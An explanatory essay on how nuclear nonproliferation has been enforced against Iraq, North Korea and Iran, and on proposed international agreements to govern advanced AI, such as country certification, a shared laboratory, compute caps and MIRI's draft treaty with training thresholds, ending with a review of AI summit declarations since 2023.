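In the late 1970s France built a research reactor for Iraq near Baghdad, usually called Osirak. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had reported no violation there, but the Israeli government believed Saddam Hussein would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor started operating, Israeli aircraft destroyed it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack but did not penalise Israel.

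Defenders of the strike point out that Iraq invaded Kuwait nine years later, and that expelling its army would have been far more dangerous for a coalition if Iraq had had nuclear weapons. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer disputes part of this in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She finds that Iraq had only been drifting towards a weapons option before 1981, and that the attack led Saddam to start a determined secret programme. It enriched uranium, which was slower than making plutonium but easier to hide. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

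So the strike probably delayed Iraq but also made it more determined. Saddam might have started a secret programme anyway, since he was already at war with Iran. Syria does not seem to have tried again after Israel bombed a reactor there in 2007, so an attack does not always make a state try harder.

### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

After a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had to declare and hand over its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes and its longer-range missiles, and admit inspectors to any site they chose. The trade embargo would continue until it complied. Few states have accepted such intrusive verification, and Iraq did so only because it had lost a war.

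Iraq's declarations were false. In June 1991 inspectors caught up with a convoy of lorries carrying uranium enrichment equipment, and Iraqi soldiers fired shots to drive them off. In September Iraqi troops held an inspection team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it had found documents about the nuclear programme. Within a few years the inspectors had still dismantled the nuclear programme and destroyed most of Iraq's chemical weapons. Iraq did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995, and it revealed much more that August after Saddam's son-in-law defected.

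The embargo impoverished ordinary Iraqis, and France, Russia and China increasingly wanted to relax it. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years.

In November 2002 the Council unanimously gave Iraq a last chance to cooperate, and inspectors went back. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. He added that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States and Britain could not win the Council's support for a war and invaded on 20 March without it.

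An American-led search team concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons. By the time American troops left in 2011, the war had killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians and about 4,500 American soldiers.

Inspections and sanctions had therefore disarmed Iraq, but the two governments most worried about its weapons did not believe it. Saddam was partly to blame. Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret, so it could not prove they were gone, and he later told American interrogators that he had not wanted Iran to know how weak he was. He had a reason to bluff, as Fearon's theory would predict. But in March 2003 the inspectors were close to establishing that the weapons were gone, which did not require an invasion.

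### North Korea, from a freeze to a bomb

In 1992, inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The inspectors asked to see two waste sites, and in March 1993 North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

The American government considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon in 1994. Its commanders warned that a war could cause hundreds of thousands of casualties, because Seoul, the South Korean capital, lies within range of North Korean artillery. That October, the United States instead made a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium programme under inspection in return for a promise of fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making bombs.

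The freeze lasted eight years, although the promised reactors fell far behind schedule and North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium. When American officials confronted North Korea about the enrichment in October 2002, the deal collapsed. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already given all but one day of that notice in 1993.

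Critics of the American decision to stop oil shipments to North Korea think it gave up a working freeze on plutonium production because of an enrichment programme that was years from producing a bomb. Defenders of the decision reply that a government already cheating would have built a bomb eventually. Both may be right, but the plutonium route was much faster. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

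The Security Council responded with sanctions, and China and Russia voted for them. North Korea carried out five more tests between 2009 and 2017 (listed in Asharq Al-Awsat's *After Veto, Russia Says Big Powers Need to Stop ‘Strangling’ North Korea*), and the Council kept tightening the sanctions. At first they mainly covered weapons and luxury goods. By the end of 2017 the Council had banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, limited its imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year and ordered other countries to send North Korean workers home.

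These sanctions depended heavily on China, which handled more than nine-tenths of North Korea's trade. China disliked the tests but seems to have feared a collapse on its border more. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea for the first time. A year later they refused to condemn a North Korean satellite launch that broke earlier resolutions (Asharq Al-Awsat, *US, Allies Clash with Russia, China*).

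In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea. Russian officials said the experts had become a tool of the West and accused the United States of trying to strangle North Korea. Russia also had a more practical motive, because North Korea was supplying it with shells for its war in Ukraine.

The sanctions remain legally in force. They have no end date, so lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto. Russia and China cannot repeal them but can make them much harder to enforce. In April 2026, two years after the panel closed, the Council met to discuss North Korea's "continued violations", according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Open Briefing* (2026). Security Council Report notes that by August the committee overseeing the sanctions still had no chair for the year, because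 members could not agree on who should lead the Council's committees. SIPRI estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 nuclear warheads.

### The 2015 agreement with Iran

An Iranian opposition group exposed a secret enrichment site at Natanz in 2002. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that the IAEA and Western governments believe Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Iran insists its work has always been peaceful. In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

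In 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the Security Council's five permanent members and Germany. Iran promised to get rid of most of its enriched uranium, accept close monitoring and enrich new uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent needed for a bomb. In return, the other countries lifted many of their sanctions and the Council suspended its own.

The negotiators expected that Russia or China might one day veto the return of UN sanctions, so they designed a procedure called "snapback":

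1. A party to the agreement complains to the Council that Iran has seriously broken its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions suspended.
3. If it passes none, the old sanctions return automatically.

Any permanent member could veto the resolution in the second step, so a veto could restore sanctions but not block them. Russia and China accepted this in 2015, which shows that powerful states will sometimes give up the power to protect a partner, at least over one country and for a limited period.

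In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. Trump objected that the main limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began exceeding them. It also stopped much of the monitoring, and in June 2022 it removed the agency's remaining cameras and other equipment installed under the agreement. IAEA (2025) warns that the agency can never fully reconstruct what Iran produced without that monitoring, including its stock of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

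The American withdrawal made the commitment problem worse. Sanctions can persuade a government to comply only if it believes that compliance will end them. Iran had complied and lost the benefit anyway, so any later American offer was bound to be less believable.

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, the process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, in August 2025. Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, but nine Security Council members voted against it and two abstained, according to Middle East Eye. The sanctions returned in September.

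Russia and China do not accept that the UN sanctions on Iran returned. They argue that all the sanctions ended on 18 October 2025, when the Security Council's resolution on the nuclear agreement was due to expire. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how the two countries have since blocked the appointment of experts and updates to the sanctions list, which need consensus. Their dispute with the other members also kept the Council from choosing committee chairs for 2026, so the committee on North Korea had no chair. Snapback prevented a veto from blocking the return of the sanctions, but it could not make Russia and China help enforce them.

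### The strikes on Iran and their aftermath

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if it enriched the material further. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, largely because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that they did not believe Iran was building a weapon. Israel argued that it could not wait because Iran was getting too close to having a weapon.

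The strikes destroyed one of Iran's three working enrichment plants and at least badly damaged the other two, ThePrint reports. They also ended most inspections. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspectors could return, but Iran declared the agreement over in November, according to a Persian version of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak.

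Diplomacy did no better after the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire in April halted most of the fighting, and in June Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that envisaged diluting Iran's enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. Three weeks later, Trump declared it over. The deadline for a final agreement passed on 17 August, according to Global Times' *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

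On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, says the board had to report Iran after its June 2025 finding but had waited to give Iran more time. The Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) calls the move largely symbolic, since Russia and China can veto any new sanctions.

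The war has hurt the countries enforcing the ban as well as Iran. Ben Ari (2026) reported in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* that after six months the war was draining American military stocks and political support. The United States is still blockading Iranian ports, and Iran is still attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz. On 4 December oil prices were more than 30 percent higher than before the war, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Trump said that day that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government, and he has repeatedly said he no longer needs a deal. Iran's foreign minister said on 5 December that talks were still possible if the United States was serious.

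### What inspectors can still see

Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost every day. In the three months before its report of 13 November 2026, inspectors made only two visits, both to the Bushehr nuclear power station, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

| What the IAEA needs to check | What it knew in November 2026 |
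|---|---|
| 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent | Neither where it is nor what condition it is in |
| 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium | Not where it is |
| A fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan | Neither its exact location nor whether it contains nuclear material |
| The bombed sites | Only what it can observe from a distance |
| Bushehr power station | Inspectors still have access |

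Iran told the IAEA about the Isfahan plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that day. They have never seen the plant, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Satellite images from early 2026 showed vehicles regularly visiting the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's current head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that remote monitoring had found no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the bombed sites, but that "nothing replaces access", according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. The IAEA has not found that Iran is making a bomb, but it cannot rule it out.

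Iran argues that it cannot safely admit inspectors while the United States and Israel threaten to attack the same sites. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, also said in November that Iran had built facilities underground because of the threat of attack. The argument against admitting inspectors is partly an excuse, since Iran was obstructing them long before anyone bombed it. But attacks have followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and the United States is offering 20 million dollars for information about the programme. A government that expects its enemies to choose targets from inspection reports has a strong reason to keep inspectors out.

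The strikes slowed Iran's enrichment, perhaps by years. But Shafaq News reports that the IAEA's overall assessment had hardly changed by June 2026, despite three months of a war meant partly to stop Iran from getting a bomb. Bombing destroyed the plants that inspectors had been watching, and the inspectors could no longer find the uranium. Anyone defending the strikes has to argue that slowing enrichment mattered more than keeping the information inspectors had.

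### Who gets punished

Iraq, North Korea and Iran were all much weaker than the states punishing them, and none had a usable nuclear arsenal when the pressure began. Nobody has tried similar enforcement against the five nuclear powers the NPT recognises, although many other parties to the treaty think the five have broken their promise to pursue disarmament.

States that never joined the treaty also faced fairly light penalties. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after their nuclear tests in 1998 but lifted most of them within a few years. In 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology exempted India from their ban on selling to countries without full inspections. The Security Council has never imposed sanctions on Israel over its nuclear weapons. Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2025 had no nuclear weapons, yet they were punished far more severely than these three countries,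 which had built them.

Joining a strict new treaty gives other states a legal basis for demanding inspections and for punishing a refusal, so a government that expects to be under suspicion has a reason not to join. The cases of India and Israel do not by themselves show that staying out is safer, because both countries also benefited from good relations with the United States.

Some governments may also conclude that only nuclear weapons will keep them safe. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited the fates of Gaddafi and Saddam as reasons to keep their weapons.

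The comparison is limited because North Korea's artillery had already deterred an American attack in 1994, when the country had at most enough plutonium for one or two bombs. A state without that kind of protection is in most danger while it is still trying to build a weapon, as Iraq and Iran both found. Most governments may learn from this that a bomb would keep them safe once they had it, but that they could be attacked while trying to get one.

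### The states that stopped or never started

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. By most counts, about thirty states have explored building a bomb and ten have succeeded, including South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons. The other twenty or so stopped before they had one, and more than 160 states never seriously tried.

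Very few of the countries that stopped pursuing nuclear weapons did so because they were bombed. Sweden decided that nuclear weapons would add little to its security. Argentina and Brazil ended their rivalry and opened their nuclear sites to each other's inspectors. South Korea and Taiwan stopped largely because the United States, which protected them, threatened to withdraw its support.

Iraq, North Korea and Iran are a biased sample for judging what enforcement can do. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of American sanctions works mainly by deterring states that depend on the United States from starting a weapons programme. Governments therefore impose sanctions mostly on states that the threat failed to deter, which makes sanctions look less effective than they are.

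The large number of states without a programme does not prove that enforcement works. Many had no enemy that would justify building a bomb, or lacked the money and industry to try, and others relied on an ally's nuclear weapons. Miller's argument also depends on the target needing something from the state threatening it. South Korea needed American troops, but North Korea needed very little from the United States and could get most of what it lacked from China.

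## Proposals for a global body over advanced AI and their answers to refusal

Most proposals for governing advanced AI try to use the kind of dependence that helped end South Korea's bomb programme. Only a few countries make the chips that train the largest models, so a state that refuses to join an agreement might have nothing to train them on. The proposals differ mainly in how many governments must agree before this pressure exists and what those governments would have to give up.

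### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, set out the design that needs the least consent at the start. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or individual AI systems. It would work like this:

1. A group of like-minded states founds the organisation and agrees on minimum standards. For example, a country might have to license any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 24 zeros) and any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
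2. The organisation audits each country's laws and checks whether its regulator can enforce them.
3. Participating states ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries.
4. They also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those countries.

Civil aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and the United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short. The new AI organisation would not need special treaty powers, because each state would enforce the standards through its own trade law. A government that refused to join would not stop the others from going ahead, but its companies would lose customers and suppliers.

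In a stricter version, a country would have to write the trade bans into its own law to earn a certificate. Governments often leave it to one another to punish rule-breakers, but here they would have to change their own laws to avoid taking part in the punishment. The stricter version would be harder to launch, and Trager and colleagues warn that if a key market left, others might follow. The scheme may therefore need the largest markets to keep going, even if a smaller group could start it.

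The design also has a large gap because it covers only civilian AI. A state could run a dangerous project under its armed forces and keep its certificate. Trager and colleagues accept this limit because they expect serious risks to appear first in private companies and expect military arms control to take longer.

### Sharing one laboratory or one stock of chips

A more ambitious group of designs would take control of the most advanced AI away from individual states. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure facility as the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everywhere else, members would order cloud computing companies to stop training runs above a limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ operations. Members would also deny chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to states that stayed out or broke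 the rules. In return, members would share the results, beginning with scientific advances such as new medicines.

Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and China leading the project with some early supporters, and promising from the start that every other country could join. They do not address whether any of this is politically feasible. The states with the leading companies would have to shut down their own programmes and hand the work to a shared laboratory, which is close to what the United States would have had to do under the Baruch Plan of 1946. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that wide membership makes secrets harder to keep. They suggest letting every state join the ban but only some take part in the most sensitive research. Most members would then have to trust the few inside to share what they found.

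Another design would gather most of the world's advanced computing at a few monitored sites, under an organisation modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s. A minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could switch off machines they considered dangerous. The organisation might later share out computing partly by population and need. Smaller states would have far more influence than under most other designs, so the United States and China would find it hard to accept. A willing group such as France, Britain and their neighbours could start the organisation, but it would not achieve its purpose until both countries joined.

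### Treaties that ask for a lot or a little

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, has three phases. The first aims to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, the second builds an oversight system that can survive rogue projects and rivalry between states, and the third develops the science needed to keep powerful AI under human control. The 20-year ban needs the consent of every state that might become capable of developing superintelligence in that time, or a way to stop those that refuse.

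Other proposed treaties would require less or cover less. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a worldwide limit on training compute, borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a treaty that would allow development above a compute threshold under strict oversight.

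Duncan Cass-Beggs and others have proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges, which *New AI safety treaty paper out* cites. In a framework convention, states first agree on general aims and a way of working together, then negotiate separate protocols with binding limits. The Montreal Protocol, for example, followed a 1985 ozone convention that set no limits on any chemical. Nearly every state might join such a convention on AI because it would require little at first, but each could still refuse the binding protocols.

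The table compares these designs with a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence.

| Design | Whose consent it needs | What happens to a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | A group of states, including some large markets | It loses trade in AI products and chips |
| Multinational consortium | The states with leading developers and chip suppliers | It gets no chips and no share of the benefits |
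| Organisation controlling computing | A willing group first, then the United States and China | It loses access to shared computing and faces growing pressure |
| *A Narrow Path* | In effect, every state that could build superintelligence within 20 years | It faces an oversight system designed to withstand rogue projects |
| Framework convention | Very few states to begin, then the essential states for each protocol | It stays free of the protocol's limits |
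| MIRI draft | The United States, China and the main chip-making countries | It gets no chips, and members may act to stop dangerous projects |

### The MIRI draft

The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), has fifteen articles. It would forbid superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades.

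An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Both would have to agree to any new Council decision, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that does the daily work. The head of that body could change some limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Other powerful states might negotiate seats later. Scher and colleagues want few members so that the Council can revise the rules quickly, but a disagreement between the United States and China could still stop it from tightening a limit in time.

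The limits are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Training a large model takes an enormous number of them, and models trained with more tend to be more capable.

| Limit | Amount | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored threshold | 10²² operations | Smaller training runs need no approval. Larger ones need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
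| Retraining limit | 10²³ operations | Nobody may carry out further training above this amount on models that existed before the agreement |
| Strict threshold | 10²⁴ operations | Nobody may train a new model above this amount, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Cluster limit | 16 H100-equivalents | Any larger group of AI chips must be in a declared and monitored facility |

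The H100 is an AI chip from the American company Nvidia that can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. An H100-equivalent is the same amount of computing power from any kind of chip. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so the cluster limit would affect very few individuals. It would, however, make a large secret training run extremely slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that, under realistic but favourable conditions, sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A data centre with 16,000 H100s would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 18 hours.

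Companies already train models above the strict threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models. Members would also restrict research into better training methods and more powerful AI chips, because both would make small clusters more dangerous.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments lack the political will for a full ban today. They describe a gradual route to one, starting with a joint American and Chinese declaration, followed by confidential exchanges about data centres and trials of inspection methods.

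### What other countries would get for joining

Members could buy AI chips fairly easily and run existing models on them under supervision. Non-members would get neither chips nor the equipment to make them. In a post on countries outside the agreement, MIRI adds other inducements. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial applications. Poorer members would get technical help, and richer members would pay part of their costs. The coalition would ban imports of AI services from non-members, so that their companies could not undercut members' firms by ignoring the safety rules. If none of this worked, members could turn to sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

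The threat to cut off outsiders is more convincing with chips than it was with oil in 1936, because so few companies control the supply. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Three South Korean and American companies dominate the market for their memory.

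The agreement therefore needs the consent of more than two governments. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could each seriously damage it by refusing to enforce the export bans. Taiwan is a particularly difficult case because its status is disputed. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

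### Whether partial membership could be enough

Scher and colleagues think a halt must eventually cover every country. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused but did nothing about anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

MIRI still argues that the agreement could work before everyone joins. States without many chips could not finish a very large training run in a reasonable time, and the chips they already had would gradually wear out. Inspectors at members' data centres could check that outsiders were not renting machines for forbidden work. Members would bar their citizens from helping such projects abroad and share intelligence about the projects.

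But MIRI gives a long list of ways in which non-members could cause trouble, even if most of them never tried to build superintelligence:

- Monitoring them costs money, which discourages small states from joining early, when there are many outsiders to watch and few members to pay for it.
- A member could secretly move forbidden research to a country outside the agreement.
- Researchers could move there too, and even a few could make a big difference because so few people can do this work.
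- Scientists there could discover better algorithms or chips that make smaller clusters dangerous.
- A model from outside could be more capable than anything members have, which would make it more dangerous to run.
- Companies there could undercut members' firms, which would then lobby their own governments not to join.
- One state could race to build superintelligence, and members that doubted they could stop it might leave and race as well.

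The last of these is the most serious, because a single holdout could bring down the agreement even if it did not succeed itself. The others would mostly make membership more burdensome, and the coalition could offset some of that burden with money and market access.

MIRI's comparison with nuclear weapons is not very reassuring. It wants the coalition's membership to be at least as wide as that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and cites North Korea as an example of how the world can deal with a state that breaks the rules. But North Korea built its weapons despite heavy sanctions. Since the MIRI draft treats one superintelligence anywhere as a threat to everyone, the coalition would have to be much better at stopping violators. Its best reason for hope is that advanced chips are much harder to make or smuggle in large numbers than what North Korea needed for its weapons.

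### Whether every informed state would agree

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make a more optimistic argument about consent. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) maintains that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, including its builders. On the book's website, they answer the question *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* with "Not if they understand the threat." They argue that leaders sometimes risk war but do not seek their own destruction, and note that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons.

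If building superintelligence were suicide and every leader knew it, no state would gain by free-riding. But leaders may estimate the danger differently, and the website concedes that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone.

The website describes those odds as badly wrong, but they are close to what many well-informed people believe. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most put it below 10 percent. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome, but a government could study the subject carefully without reaching that conclusion.

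A leader could support a ban without sharing MIRI's estimate. Suppose a leader counts the present situation as 0, safe superintelligence as a gain of 1 and extinction as a loss of L. With a 5 percent chance of extinction, building superintelligence has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05L, so the leader should hold back if L is more than 19. At 10 percent, the threshold falls to 9. Many leaders would surely set L much higher than that, because extinction would kill everyone they know.

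This reasoning assumes that nobody else will build superintelligence. If a rival is going to build it anyway, and the danger is the same whoever does, a leader who holds back gives up the chance of winning without becoming any safer. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has explained his own part in the race similarly, saying that it would happen without him. So a leader who took the danger seriously might sign a ban that covered every capable rival, but keep racing if one of them stayed out.

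The comparison with North Korea also has a weakness. North Korea's nuclear weapons are useful as a deterrent even if it never fires them, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would be deadly as soon as someone built it. A leader who saw superintelligence as another deterrent would want it.

*If Anyone Builds It* also argues that frightened great powers could pressure a leader who disagreed. It imagines the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain making clear that they would treat any attempt as a threat to their survival. Abecassis, one of the draft's authors, similarly compares the agreement to defensive alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat.

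That might well work against a small state. But it no longer requires agreement from every state, only from the strongest, and it would help little if the unconvinced leader governed the United States or China. Former enemies have also usually joined forces against an enemy they could see. An alliance against superintelligence would have to form before anyone had built it, while members still disagreed about how dangerous it would be.

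### Cheaper training and Chinese chips

Controlling the chips will matter less if training needs fewer of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that it might fall by a factor of as much as 60 a year for developers catching up with a level others had already reached.

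At the slower rate, the number of operations needed to train a model that takes 10²⁴ today would fall to 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could then train it in about a week. At the faster rate, the same drop would take just over a year.

The agreement's restrictions on research should slow this decline, since most of the research takes place in countries that would be members. Outsiders would also have fewer new models to learn from. MIRI thinks a rogue state would need many years to make up for its lack of chips. But ideas are much easier to hide than data centres, and nobody has tested how well such a research ban would work.

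The Council could lower the limits in response, but each reduction would bring more people under inspection. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor all of those computers, and think it would be wrong to try. By then an agreement among a few chip-making countries would no longer be enough, because almost every state would have to take part.

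The effect of China's growing chip industry would depend on whether China joined. MIRI describes the industry's progress as slow, though Scher and colleagues note that it already produces some notable AI chips. Inspectors would monitor China's factories like any others if it joined, but if it stayed out, it could supply itself and sell to other holdouts, as American companies sold oil to Italy in 1935 and 1936. That is a particular problem for the certification scheme, which a group of like-minded states could start without China.

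As Chinese chips improve, China also has less to gain from access to foreign ones, so other countries would have to offer it something else. Safety from an American superintelligence might be enough if Chinese leaders feared one. Both trends favour an early agreement, because over time governments will need to persuade more states and will have less to offer China, the most important of them.

### Two governments deciding for everyone

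Under the MIRI draft, most countries would have to obey rules they had no vote on. They could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council could amend the agreement with only its own members' consent. The Montreal Protocol protects its parties much more, because each can refuse an amendment.

The inspection rules could also cause resentment. If Brazil wanted to train its own language model with 10²³ operations, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve it in Brazil. A government on bad terms with either country might reasonably fear a refusal that had nothing to do with safety.

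These countries would still gain a lot. They already have almost no say over what American and Chinese companies build, and they would suffer along with everyone else if it went wrong. The agreement would at least stop the race, and the Council's members would pay its regular budget. The agreement would also restrict the two most powerful members, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons.

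But the ban would affect countries unequally. The United States and China would start with the most capable models and the most chips, and a long halt would make it very hard for others to catch up. Other countries could use publicly released models, but large-scale use would require chips in monitored facilities. A government that cared more about catching up than about superintelligence would have good reason to object.

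Trager and colleagues expect countries without advanced AI to worry about being excluded, and leading countries to worry that inspections will reveal their secrets. They want both groups on the governing board, along with technical experts and civil society. The International Atomic Energy Agency offers a possible model, because its statute guarantees board seats to the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology and leaves room for others.

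The MIRI draft could give other members more influence without giving each a veto. For example, amendments could require approval from both the Council and a majority of the countries without frontier AI, much like the Montreal Protocol's double majority. The technical body could still use its 30-day power in an emergency.

The United States and China might resist even this, since they would give up the most. But they would depend on other governments to find hidden chips, report suspicious projects and stop smuggling. Those governments would probably try harder to enforce rules they had helped write.

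## What governments have accepted and refused on AI since 2023

Nearly every design for a global body over advanced AI needs the consent of the United States and China. Both have signed statements acknowledging that AI could be dangerous, but neither has agreed to limit the capabilities of its companies' models. Each has also turned down texts that dozens of other governments accepted.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

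Britain held the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Nigeria, signed its declaration, as did the European Union. They agreed that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together, but each government remained free to decide what to do at home.

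At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union went slightly further. They promised to work towards shared thresholds, meaning levels of AI capability at which the risks would be severe unless developers took precautions. The United States signed, but China, which also attended, did not.

The United States and China reversed positions at the Paris summit in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain declined. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The Paris statement required less of governments than the Seoul statement, which the United States had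 signed nine months earlier, so the change of president in January 2025 probably explains the American refusal better than anything in the text.

India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and 88 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration. This time the United States, China and Britain all joined. The declaration deals mostly with spreading the benefits of AI, and everything in it is voluntary.

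### Military AI

A separate series of summits deals with AI in warfare. In The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not.

Support fell sharply at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did. The text contained 20 principles, such as keeping humans responsible for AI weapons, testing systems thoroughly and setting out clear chains of command. Governments would also share information about their oversight, only where national security allowed.

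None of this was legally binding. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. That worry gives a government some reason to refuse even a voluntary principle, since its own officials and voters may hold it to what it signed.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

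In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts assess research on civilian AI, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses climate research. They may not prescribe policy in their reports.

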